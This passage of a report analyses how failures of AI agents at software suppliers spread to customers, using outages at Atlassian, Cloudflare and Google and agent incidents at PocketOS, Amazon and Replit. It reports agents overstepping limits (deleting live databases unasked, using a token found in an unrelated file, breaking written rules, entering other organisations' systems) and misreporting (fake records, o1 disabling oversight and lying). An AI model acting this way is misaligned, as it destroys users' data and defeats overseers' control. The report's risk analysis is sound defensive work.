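The guidance also gives detailed advice on high-stakes actions, including human approval and agreement among several agents. An organisation that strictly followed the low-risk rule would not need this advice, so the agencies probably expect many readers to use agents for riskier tasks. Their conclusion recommends starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks and deploying agents incrementally. The rule is therefore best understood as a starting point while standards mature, although a supplier whose agent handles sensitive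 records has already gone beyond low-risk tasks.

### Scope that is too narrow

Cutting an agent's permissions too far can also cause harm. Suppose the booking agent can read a dental practice's appointments but not its calendar of special opening days. It finds twelve appointments on a Sunday, concludes they are mistakes and moves them to Monday. The practice had arranged to open that Sunday, so twelve patients now have the wrong date. The agent stayed within its permissions and made a sensible inference from what it could see.

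Salesforce reports that an agent for assigning support cases worked well in testing but failed in live use because nobody had noticed that reading the comments on each case required a separate permission. It warns that such gaps can cause silent failures. Jarmak cites a practitioner's account of a year of agent deployments, in which narrow permissions left agents reasoning from incomplete information, while broad ones let small mistakes have large consequences. This is one person's report, so it does not show whether permissions are more often too narrow or too broad.

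*Permission Denied* (2026) tested 12 coding agents under increasingly strict versions of ordinary company controls, such as limited credentials and restricted network access. Under the strictest controls, success rates fell by up to 18.3 percentage points and costs rose by as much as 167.3%. The researchers checked whether tasks could still be solved under those controls, to separate the agents' own failures from tasks the controls had made impossible. Agents that failed because of the controls tended to run out of time or produce a wrong solution instead of stopping early. A supplier therefore cannot assume that an agent without enough access will stop and report the problem.

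Narrow limits can also lead to an overly broad scope, because an engineer who is repeatedly asked for permission may well approve everything the agent could ever need. Parkinson and colleagues warn that users are likely to approve broad increases in scope so they can make progress, and cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. For this reason, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging access controls by how often they block legitimate work and how much effort they require from users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

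The supplier can reduce this conflict by setting read and write permissions separately, as Jarmak recommends. The booking agent could then see the practice's opening calendar without being able to change it. But anything the agent can read may leak through its output, so wider read access is still a risk, especially with dental patients' records.

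## How far can a failure at the supplier spread among its customers?

A failure in the booking agent can reach customers by five routes. It can spread through the supplier's storage, which customers share, or through the tokens the supplier holds for customers' own systems. Synchronisation can copy wrong records onward, and an update or a setting can carry a fault to everyone who receives it. If the service stops, customers also can't do the work that depends on it. The routes differ in what a customer notices first and in how much of the harm can be undone.

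### Shared storage

In the clearest precedent, a maintenance script at Atlassian deleted the sites of 775 customers on 5 April 2022. No AI agent or attacker was involved. Atlassian sells Jira and Confluence, tools for tracking work and sharing documents, to more than 200,000 customers, and a site holds all the products that one customer has bought. Atlassian (2022) published a detailed review of the failure.

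Engineers at Atlassian wanted to remove one outdated app. The team that requested the removal gave them the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The deletion interface accepted both kinds and deleted whatever they identified, without a warning. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which interface it called but not the list of identifiers. A trial on the test system could not catch the error because the identifiers did not exist there. The script then worked on 30 live sites because those 30 identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding.

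The next run started at 07:38 and deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. Customers found their products gone, and one filed the first support ticket at 07:46. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the script had used a standard deletion process. The company declared an incident at 08:17, after the script had finished.

Most affected customers could not report the problem in the usual way, because the support form required a valid site address and the script had deleted the addresses. It had also deleted the names of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian needed days to work out who to contact. Some customers also lost Opsgenie, which companies use to alert their engineers to outages, and Statuspage, which they use to tell the public about them.

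Almost all the data survived. Atlassian put the loss at no more than five minutes of work per customer, although 57 customers first got some older databases back and had to wait for the rest. Restoring the data was slow because Atlassian had no automated way to put hundreds of customers back into storage that others were still using. It could restore one customer, or restore everyone to a new environment. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch of sites, and would have taken three weeks in total. A second method reused the old identifiers and took about 12 hours per site. The last customers got their sites back after 14 days.

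The booking supplier would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If it rolled its whole database back to yesterday to repair one hotel, the other 199 customers would lose today's bookings. It might also have no usable backup, because the booking agent can overwrite the supplier's backups, whereas nobody could alter Atlassian's. Only the length of its list seems to have kept Atlassian's script from deleting more sites, and an agent that picks its own targets has no such list.

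### Tokens for customers' own systems

With a delegated token, a failure at the supplier can cause harm inside systems that the customer runs. *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025), written from the customer's side by the chief information security officer of the bank JPMorgan Chase, gives the example of an AI service that optimises calendars and has read-only access to a company's email. Anyone who breaks into that service can read the company's confidential messages, even if the company's own defences are excellent.

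The customer often notices nothing at first, because its logs show an approved application using a valid token, as they do every day. One of the hotels in the example might first see an unexpected refund or hear from a guest about a strange email.

The customer has more control over recovery here than with shared storage. It can revoke the token itself and restore altered records from its own backups, which the supplier's agent usually cannot reach. But nobody can recall data that has already left. Cutting the connection also stops whatever the supplier was doing for the customer. Opet reports that JPMorgan Chase had to isolate certain compromised suppliers in the preceding three years.

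### Synchronised records

Suppose the agent moves 300 appointments at a dental practice to the wrong month. The booking software copies the new dates to the practice's customer-record system and emails each patient. No error message appears, because every system correctly processed the data it received. The practice probably learns of the mistake when a patient phones about the new date or the waiting room is empty.

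Someone has to correct every copy to undo this. Restoring the supplier's database repairs only the original, and the next synchronisation may not update the copies. Staff at the practice may have edited their copies in the meantime, so overwriting them could destroy good work. The practice cannot unsend the emails, but it can send 300 corrections.

Synchronisation can also defeat precautions that work well elsewhere, such as releasing code gradually. In May 2025 Google added code for checking customers' usage limits to its cloud service, and released it one region at a time. The faulty part ran only when the code read a particular kind of policy record, so it never ran during the gradual release. On 12 June a policy record with blank fields entered Google's databases. According to Google's report, which Willison (2025) quotes, replication spread the record worldwide within seconds, and the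 checking software crashed in every region. A supplier that upgrades its agent one customer at a time is exposed to the same kind of failure if every copy of the agent reads one shared table of settings.

### Pushed updates and settings

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other organisations' websites. It estimates that roughly 20% of all websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025). On 18 November 2025, its engineers changed the permissions on a database as part of work to make access control more precise. The change unintentionally made a query return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a settings file. Cloudflare sends that file to every machine in its network every few minutes to respond quickly to new kinds of automated traffic. The file was now bigger than the software on those machines allowed, and the software failed.

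People who tried to visit customers' websites saw an error page. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so those who had set rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real people. Most customers also could not log in to Cloudflare's control panel.

A bad setting is usually easy to reverse once someone has identified it. Cloudflare's engineers restored an earlier file, but identifying the problem was harder. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so each new file could be good or bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the engineers suspected an attack. An automated test had detected trouble at 11:31, but the engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. Seventeen days later, another failure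 affected 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes (Cloudflare, 2025).

Releasing changes more slowly would help, but a supplier that delays a security fix leaves its customers exposed. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) describes IT teams scrambling to fix flaws that AI had uncovered, with some patches causing system failures. Going back to the previous version restores the settings, but it doesn't bring back anything the faulty version deleted or recall anything it sent.

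### Loss of a service that customers need

A supplier's failure can stop its customers' work without affecting their data. During the Google outage, Persona, a company that sells identity checks, told its own customers that its platform was down. Persona's *Widespread platform outage due to Google Cloud issues* (2025) lists verifications among the affected functions, so Google's failure also caused problems for businesses that relied on Persona to check new clients.

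Parametrix, an insurance company that monitors more than 7,000 online service providers, reports in *GCP Outage June 2025* (2025) that the Google Cloud outage disrupted roughly 16% of them, or more than 1,100 companies, with varying severity. Opet blames this kind of exposure on the way companies now buy software, which leaves many of them dependent on a small number of providers. A single breach could not spread as far when each company ran its own software.

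This is the easiest of the five routes to notice and, in one sense, to recover from, because the data is intact when the service returns, though customers don't recover the business they lost. A dental practice that cannot open its appointment book may have to send patients home, although a practice that prints the day's list each morning would lose much less. Agents can also cause such outages. The Decoder relays a report, which Amazon disputes, that a coding agent caused a 13-hour interruption to a service for Amazon's cloud customers.

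### The blast radius as a graph

People in the industry often use "blast radius" loosely. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document about recent outages, some involving AI-assisted changes, referred to incidents with a "high blast radius". A supplier comparing two ways of setting up an agent needs a quantitative definition.

A directed graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows, can show how far a failure can spread. The points are identities (people, accounts and agents) and resources (databases, tokens, settings and so on). An arrow runs from one point to another if whoever controls the first can use, change or control the second without fresh authorisation. The agent's blast radius is the set of all points reachable from it by following arrows. If a person has to approve a step, that arrow is removed, and the blast radius no longer includes the points that could be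 reached only through it.

*SoK* (2025), a survey of research on agents' permissions, describes a similar definition of an action's scope of impact as every resource the actor can reach in a graph of permissions. The authorisation system in *Overlaying Governance* (2026) uses such a graph to decide whether to allow a request. It follows chains of delegation, so if a user delegates to one agent, which delegates to another, the system treats both agents as able to act for the user.

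The booking agent's permission list has three entries: the live database, the backups and the stored tokens. The tokens give access to a payment service, an email service and a customer-record system for each of 200 customers. That adds at least 600 connections that a reviewer would not see on the list. Through many of them, a failure could also affect the money and inboxes of the customers' own clients.

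The graph also helps show which connections are worth cutting. Removing an arrow reduces the blast radius only if no other path leads to the same place. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system, *VERA*, in which revoking one delegation leaves access to a shared agent in place as long as another independent authorisation remains valid. If the supplier deletes the booking agent's token for a hotel's payment account but leaves automatic refunds switched on, the agent can still move the hotel's money by cancelling bookings.

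### Approvals, new credentials and other agents

An agent can affect some systems that aren't on its permission list, because it can reach them through somebody else's authority. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, by Christophe Parisel, identifies two reasons why an agent's reach may exceed its permissions, which it calls gatekeeping and composition.

Gatekeeping is the power to approve someone else's access. Suppose the booking agent isn't allowed to open dental patients' notes, but the supplier lets it approve support engineers' requests for temporary access to them. The notes are still in its blast radius, because a mistaken approval exposes them. Permission to issue credentials has a similar effect, which can last longer because a key the agent creates for a customer's account may keep working after the supplier has switched the agent off.

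In composition, the agent influences another agent that has different permissions. For example, the booking agent might write a note on a support case, and a billing agent might read it and pay a refund. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads. If the two can message each other, the arrow runs both ways. Even an agent that only takes orders sends back results, which can influence the agent that gave the orders. An agent's "effective autonomy" is everything it can do plus everything the agents along these arrows can do.

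Confused deputies create such arrows for people too. SpecterOps' *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (2026) describes a junior employee who runs a colleague's agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio and reaches sensitive resources through the colleague's credentials.

Some arrows between agents matter more than others, so Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation. The measure puts all the resources in a tree, like folders on a computer, and uses the deepest folder that contains both. The distance is 1/2 if that folder is the root, 1/8 if it is one level down, 1/32 if it is two levels down, and so on. A multiplier between 1 and 2 increases the distance for sensitive resources. Parisel draws an arrow between two agents only if they can affect each other and the distance their combined permissions span reaches a threshold that the organisation sets.

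In Parisel's invented company, one agent requests releases and supplies evidence to a queue, and a second agent reads the evidence and decides whether to grant them. Each has a span of about 0.22, below the limit of 0.5 for a single agent. The pair still fails the test because the agent requesting a release can influence the agent that grants it, a problem that reviewing each agent's permissions separately would miss.

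The measure is less suited to counting customers. If the supplier keeps each of its 200 customers in a separate folder, all inside one called "customers", an agent that can reach two customers gets a distance of 1/8 before the multiplier. An agent that can reach all 200 gets the same 1/8, because the theory uses the largest distance between any two resources. Parisel also acknowledges that reading a record and deleting it count the same, and that the theory leaves out time and loss of service. It would therefore be of little use in analysing the Atlassian outage. The measure works better for finding suspicious combinations, and the supplier still has to count the customers and judge the harm separately.

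### Weighing harm and reversibility

A list of 603 connections gives no indication of which ones matter. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 for each resource, with three parts. Scope is the share of people or systems affected, irreversibility is how much of the harm would remain after the organisation's target recovery time, and sensitivity depends on the type of data. With Muruaga's default weights, the formula is:

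score = 0.4 × scope + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14 and a live company database scores 0.88. Sending an email outside the company scores 0.78, higher than the 0.72 for a customer's personal record, because nobody can take back a sent email.

For the booking database, the formula's score depends heavily on whether the agent can overwrite the backups. Scope is 1, since all 200 customers are in the database, and we can assume a sensitivity of 0.6. If the agent cannot touch the backups, irreversibility might be 0.3, and the score is 0.64. If it can overwrite them, irreversibility rises to 1 and the score to 0.92. In Jarmak's terms, the live data and the backups are then in one failure domain, a set of things that a single fault can destroy together. The supplier could bring the score back down by blocking the agent's access to the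 backups, without changing its access to the live database.

The weights are a starting point, not a measurement. Because the parts are added together, a change that hits every customer but takes a second to undo scores 0.4 if sensitivity is zero, the same as an irreversible change to something hardly anyone uses. The scores are therefore more useful for deciding what to look at first than for estimating losses.

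Muruaga also gives each agent a budget of these scores, and proves that a sub-agent's blast radius cannot exceed the delegating agent's. The proof requires software outside the model to narrow the permissions at each delegation and to carry over the budget already spent. The proof doesn't rule out the case that worries Parisel, in which an agent influences a separate agent that already has wider permissions.

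### The 200 customers in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the booking agent carries out 50,000 repairs a year and 1 in 10,000 fails harmfully. The supplier should then expect 5 harmful failures a year.

If each customer has a separate credential and the agent holds only one at a time, each failure harms one customer, so five failures a year harm about five customers. With the shared credential, most failures still harm only the customer whose booking the agent was working on, but suppose 2% of them harm all 200. The mean number of customers harmed per failure is then 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 200 = 4.98, so five failures a year harm 24.9 customers on average.

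Failures that hit every customer happen 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 times a year on average. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5%, in a given year and about 39% over five years.

The mean of 24.9 combines two very different kinds of year. In about nine years out of ten, about 5 customers suffer harm, the same as with separate credentials. In the remaining year, 200 do. A supplier could easily run the agent for several years and conclude that the shared credential was causing no extra harm.

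As a middle course, the supplier can divide its customers into ten groups of 20 and give each group its own credential. The table assumes that 2% of failures then affect a whole group.

| Credentials | Mean customers harmed a year | Most customers one failure can harm |
|---|---|---|
| One for each customer | 5 | 1 |
| One for each group of 20 | 6.9 | 20 |
| One for all 200 | 24.9 | 200 |

If a better model halved the failure rate, failures under the shared credential would harm a mean of about 12.5 customers a year, and the worst case would remain 200. That mean is still higher than the 6.9 for groups of 20 with the original model.

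The number of customers affected understates the difference, because customers wait longer for recovery when many need it at once, as Atlassian found. Suppose the supplier can restore 20 customers a day. If only one needs restoring, it waits one day. If all 200 do, the last 20 wait ten days, and the total wait is 1,100 customer-days, an average of 5.5 days per customer.

The supplier could not learn the 2% from experience. At these rates, a failure that hits every customer occurs once in 500,000 repairs. To be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher, the supplier would need about 1.5 million repairs without such a failure, which would take 30 years. It would have to use the graph instead to work out what a single failure could reach.

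### Time to stop

The figure of 5 customers for separate credentials is based on each failure being a separate event. But an agent that misreads a date format would repeat the mistake with each customer's credential until somebody stopped it. The number of customers harmed is then either the total number of customers or the rate at which the agent reaches them multiplied by the time it takes to stop it, whichever is smaller.

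customers hit = min(N, rate × time to stop)

At 2 customers a second, the agent reaches all 200 in 100 seconds, probably before anyone has read an alert. At one customer a minute, it harms 5 customers if someone stops it after five minutes. Limiting the agent's speed therefore protects customers even if the agent is no more accurate. But the limit helps only if someone is watching. Left running overnight at one customer a minute, the agent would still reach all 200 in three hours and twenty minutes.

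Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. At a steady pace, it would have deleted around 300 by the time the first customer complained, eight minutes after the start. A failure spreading at the same speed would reach all 200 of the booking supplier's customers in a little over five minutes, so a supplier that relied on complaints to detect it would get the first one too late to protect any of them.

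Stopping a failure also takes time after it is detected. Cloudflare's automated test detected the problem within three minutes of the first customer errors, but engineers took almost three more hours to stop the bad files because they did not know the cause. An operator who can switch off the agent without first diagnosing the fault would save much of that time. Quiet errors, such as wrong appointment dates, may take days to detect.

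### What the calculation misses

The biggest gap is connections and credentials that nobody knew about. The Vercel employee whose AI tool let attackers in had clicked "Allow All" when connecting it. From then on, the security of Vercel's documents and email depended partly on the security of the tool's maker, but no one had mapped that dependency. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026) argues that narrower permissions would have reduced the damage, but Vercel still would not have known that the connection existed.

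An agent can find such a connection by itself. The Indian Express' *'No warning, no confirmation'* (2026) reports that the agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found elsewhere in the system. Companies also often cannot see which other firms their suppliers depend on, according to Opet.

Unknown paths seem to be common. The CyberWire's *From Access to Attack Paths* reports that every organisation using BloodHound Enterprise, a program for mapping such paths, had at least one ordinary account with a path to critical resources. On average, 70% of ordinary users had a path to a high-value target. SpecterOps sells the program, and organisations that buy it may be unusually complicated or worried, so the 70% figure may not apply to others. An agent also might not follow a mapped path by accident.

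A single missing arrow can greatly change the result. Suppose the supplier has given every customer a separate credential but thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that an old key for the whole database is still in a file the agent can read. If the key exists, the mean returns to 24.9 customers a year. The supplier's overall estimate rises only from 5 to about 7, but the worst case returns to 200.

The calculation also treats all customers alike. Losing a day's bookings is an inconvenience for a driving school, but it may leave a dental practice's patients in pain. The calculation also counts only the supplier's 200 customers, not the thousands of people who had booked with them.

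The 2% figure applies only to accidents, because it is based on the assumption that most mistakes affect only the customer whose booking the agent was repairing. An intruder who steals the shared credential can deliberately attack all 200 customers.

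## What happens when the agent makes a mistake and no attacker is involved?

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS in nine seconds. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for rental businesses, mostly car-rental firms, to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It is also a customer of Railway, which hosts its database. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.

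Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* appeared the next day and gives the view of PocketOS, which Crane founded. Railway replied the following Tuesday with Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The accounts agree about the command the agent sent but disagree about the credential and the backups.

### How PocketOS lost its database

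The agent was doing a routine job in staging, the test copy of the product, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

The agent needed a credential to do this, so it looked for one and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent used the token to send Railway a single command with the volume's identifier, and Railway's API immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database.

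Mediafax's *Incident AI major*, a Romanian news report that cites The Guardian, says Crane was watching as the agent deleted the data. If so, having a person watch made no difference, because nine seconds is too short to read a command, understand it and stop it.

Crane says PocketOS did not know that a token made for web addresses could also delete volumes, and that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed. A Railway token can cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project, and a project token can cover a single environment such as staging. The PocketOS token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab admits the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

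Abdelwahab seems to be right about environments, but Crane has a point about operations. The three kinds of token differ in how much of an account they cover, and Abdelwahab doesn't describe any of them as allowing a change of web address without also allowing the deletion of a volume. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, as seems likely, even the narrowest suitable token might have let the agent delete the live database.

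The backups seemed to disappear along with the data. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and Crane quotes the warning "wiping a volume deletes all backups" from its documentation. The most recent other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure, whether or not a customer has set up backups. The deletion had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen, so PocketOS spent the weekend acting as though they were gone.

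### What the rental businesses lost

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Three months of reservations were missing. The accounts of businesses that had signed up with PocketOS in that time were missing too, although the payment company Stripe was still charging them.

Crane restored the three-month-old copy and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from Stripe's payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Connections to these outside systems preserved information that the main database had lost, though such connections can also spread an error. The rental businesses still had to do the rebuilding, even though they had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway.

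Railway recovered the data on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes after they made contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, ABC News). But Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later Railway still could not say whether recovery was possible. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come from reaching someone who could fix the problem.

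Some accounts of the case do not reflect the recovery. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), published a month after the recovery, still says that some recent data was permanently lost. Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. The lasting harm was probably a weekend of disrupted business and manual work, plus having to merge the weekend's new records with the recovered ones.

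PocketOS was also lucky that the agent deleted a whole volume. In a thread on Railway's forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the operator of a children's science-education business had erased data inside a live database and asked for the same kind of recovery. Someone replied that the situations were very different, because Railway has safeguards for the deletion of a whole volume. If the agent had deleted only the reservations and not the volume, the harm might have been harder to reverse.

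### Who made which mistake

The model, PocketOS and Railway each contributed to the loss.

| Party | What it did wrong | Its own version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent (Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6) | Treated deletion as a repair, used a token from an unrelated file, and did not check which system used the volume | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic |
| PocketOS | Kept an account-wide token where the agent could read it, and had no recent backup outside the volume | Crane says PocketOS did not know what the token could do, and blames Cursor and Railway |
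| Railway | Let programs delete a volume instantly, and made it easy to create a token with too much access | Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with full permissions and an old part of the API that lacked a delay |

Crane says very little in the post about PocketOS's part. The company's customers could not operate without its software, yet it kept the only recent copy of their records in a backup feature whose documentation described this very weakness. Where backups are stored is one of the first things to check, even if it may be unreasonable to expect a small company to read everything its hosting company publishes.

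Crane's criticism of Railway's API is stronger, and Railway has in effect accepted it. Railway's dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab explains that deployment scripts relied on the API to carry out any authenticated command. That is reasonable for scripts, because a programmer has planned their deletions, but much riskier with agents. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

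If that delay had been in place on 24 April, PocketOS would probably have lost a few minutes to the same mistake by the same model. A different model might not have made the mistake, but PocketOS could not have relied on that. Crane points out that the company was already using Anthropic's flagship model, not a cheaper one.

The agent also overreached somewhat, since searching for another credential went beyond its assigned job. But it was still trying to finish that job, on systems that PocketOS ran, and the damage happened because it was wrong about which data the volume held.

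### Amazon's disputed outage

Amazon has had a public argument about a similar event involving one of its own agents. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. A 13-hour interruption followed. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", had occurred after engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervention.

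Amazon rejects this account. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, it attributes the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. A later Financial Times report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, places the outage in parts of mainland China. According to the same report, Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service".

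The two explanations of the December outage can both be true. Misconfigured access controls would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, and Kiro's choice of method would explain why it did. If an agent made the change, Amazon's version still describes a badly scoped agent. The disagreement is mainly about whether to blame the person who set the permissions or the software that used them.

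The harm was much smaller than at PocketOS, even if the Financial Times' account is entirely right. Customers in one region could not look up their spending for 13 hours, whereas the rental businesses using PocketOS lost access to the records they needed to hand over cars. Kiro's reported decision was at least as drastic as the PocketOS agent's, but the harm differed because of what each system did for customers and how many of them depended on it.

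### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of such accidents comes from Cyera, which sells data-security software. Two of its researchers, Halamish and Tokarev, gathered 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. The reports came from the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions among engineers. The researchers used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify cases of damage by agents and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. They considered 344 cases verified and relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system directly harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved.

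They divide the cases by the kind of harm:

| Type | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data, code or cloud systems | 65 |
| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or excess privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical operations | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or credentials | 22 |
| Financial losses | 19 |

These figures add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one type, so exact shares would be unreliable. Deletion is clearly the largest type of visible damage, and Halamish and Tokarev say coding agents working without a confirmation step caused most of it. The hidden errors may be more common than the table suggests, because a company can't report invented records until it discovers them.

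Cyera doesn't say how many of the 188 cases reached an organisation's customers. Its published examples suggest that many did not. In one, a coding agent moved nearly all of a user's digital currency from one of their accounts to another. In another, an agent deleted much of the contents of a Windows computer while its owner was away for about 40 minutes. Both reports came from individual users on GitHub, and neither describes a supplier with customers.

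Other examples did affect customers but are weak evidence about agents' decisions. Sears Home Services, an American repair company, exposed 3.7 million customer records connected with an AI chatbot. Cyera says the data was in a publicly accessible database or API, a familiar configuration mistake that would let strangers read the records even if the chatbot did nothing wrong.

Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports a separate survey of 202 technology and security leaders, conducted for the security company Cequence Security. Seven of them, or 3.5%, said a customer or partner was most often the first to tell them about an agent's out-of-scope behaviour. This figure doesn't measure how often incidents harm customers, because customers may be harmed even when the supplier notices the problem first.

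Cyera's collection has other weaknesses. It includes three cases in which agents stuck in a loop each ran up a bill of $47,000. These could be three unrelated companies that received the same bill, or one story that was retold with different details and entered three times. The entry for PocketOS, perhaps the best-known case in the collection, is wrong about the permanent loss of data.

Halamish and Tokarev counted 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a steep rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible. More use leads to more accidents, but also to more people writing about them. The collection has no count of the tasks that agents completed safely, so it can't show whether an agent is more likely to cause damage on a given task than it was a year earlier.

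Another count from the same company shows how much such counts depend on definitions. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Eisner, 2026) examined a random sample of 500 cases and found 219 in which a system that was trying to help had done harm. One of its examples is an agent that bought $31.43 worth of groceries when a newspaper columnist had asked it only to find cheap eggs. Another is a laboratory test in which OpenAI's o1 model disabled oversight and lied about it, but harmed no real system. A count of how often companies' agents damage live systems would have to exclude the o1 case.

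Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presents the series as an introduction to a new product, Agent Guardian, so the company has an interest in making the problem look large. It acknowledges that its sources favour public and dramatic events, so the true number of accidents is probably higher than 188, even if some of the 188 don't belong. The collection is useful as a catalogue of what can go wrong, and it shows that PocketOS was not an isolated case, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a supplier's agent is to harm its customers.

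### Why written instructions failed

PocketOS had given its agent written rules, and the agent broke them. Eisner recounts a similar case from July 2025, in which an agent made by Replit, a company that sells tools for building software, deleted a live database despite instructions to make no changes, and then created thousands of fake records.

In these cases and in the Financial Times' account of Kiro, the system that held the data treated the agent's commands as permitted. At PocketOS and Amazon, the agents also seem to have treated deletion as a step in a repair. Engineers often delete a broken test system and build a new one, because it contains nothing of value. The same method is disastrous on a live system, so an agent that uses it has to identify correctly which kind of system it is working on.

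After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it and published the reply, which lists the rules the agent had broken, as a "confession". The reply is poor evidence of the agent's reasons, because a model asked to explain a disaster produces a plausible explanation from the text in its context, which may not describe what led to the command. The reply does suggest that the model had the rules available, and Crane confirms that they match the project's rules and Cursor's published instructions.

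One of those rules was "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's API, not git, so the rule did not literally apply. A human engineer would have understood that it covered databases too, and the agent acknowledged this in its reply, but only after deleting the volume.

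The other rule the agent quoted was never to guess. An agent can obey that rule only when it recognises that it is guessing. This one assumed that deleting the volume would affect only the staging environment. Even a perfectly worded ban on deleting live data might not have stopped it, since it apparently did not recognise the data as live.

A more basic reason is that PocketOS's rules were only text that influenced the model. As Crane put it, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing". Railway's API had no access to the rules, so when it received a valid token and a command to delete a volume, it deleted the volume.

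Cursor did advertise a stronger safeguard. Crane quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands likely to damage live systems. Crane says this safeguard failed, but does not say whether PocketOS had switched it on or why it let the command through. Crane also cites a case from December 2025 in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the message, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed that to a critical bug in how the product enforced its planning mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything.

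Despite these examples, a clear rule may well prevent most of the mistakes it describes, since people write about the times an agent ignored a rule and rarely about the times it followed one. But a supplier still needs to know what happens when its agent breaks a rule, particularly if the agent does the same job many thousands of times.

Suppose the booking supplier tells its agent never to delete a booking whose deposit has not cleared. If the agent comes across 5,000 such bookings a year and follows the rule 99.9% of the time, it will delete about five of them, using a credential that covers all 200 customers.

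The agent can also follow the rule and still wrongly delete a booking. It might read an hour-old copy of a hotel's record, see no deposit outstanding, and delete a booking that a guest has just paid for. If the database blocked the deletion of any booking with an uncleared deposit, it would check the current record and stop the deletion despite the agent's mistake.

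## What happens when the agent goes beyond its task into other organisations' systems?

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database stayed within its user's hosting account. In a series of cases in 2026, agents entered the systems of organisations that had never given them access, usually while looking for something to help with an assigned task. Most of these organisations did not notice, and several had no connection with the company running the agent. One, an IT services firm in India, was connected to the agents' work only through a customer.

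### The IT services firm in Noida

On 15 October 2026 CERT-In, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, issued an advisory that it rated critical. AI developers had told the agency that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations while doing research and evaluation work on the internet. ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that the agents read business records, some containing personal data. They got in with credentials and connection settings exposed in application settings, public code repositories and cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. CERT-In concluded that the models had gone beyond what their tasks authorised.

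The advisory does not name the organisations, the AI companies or the models. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that the advisory also omits how many organisations or records the agents reached. Most of the detail about individual cases comes from one senior government official, who told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither company had answered the newspaper's questions before publication.

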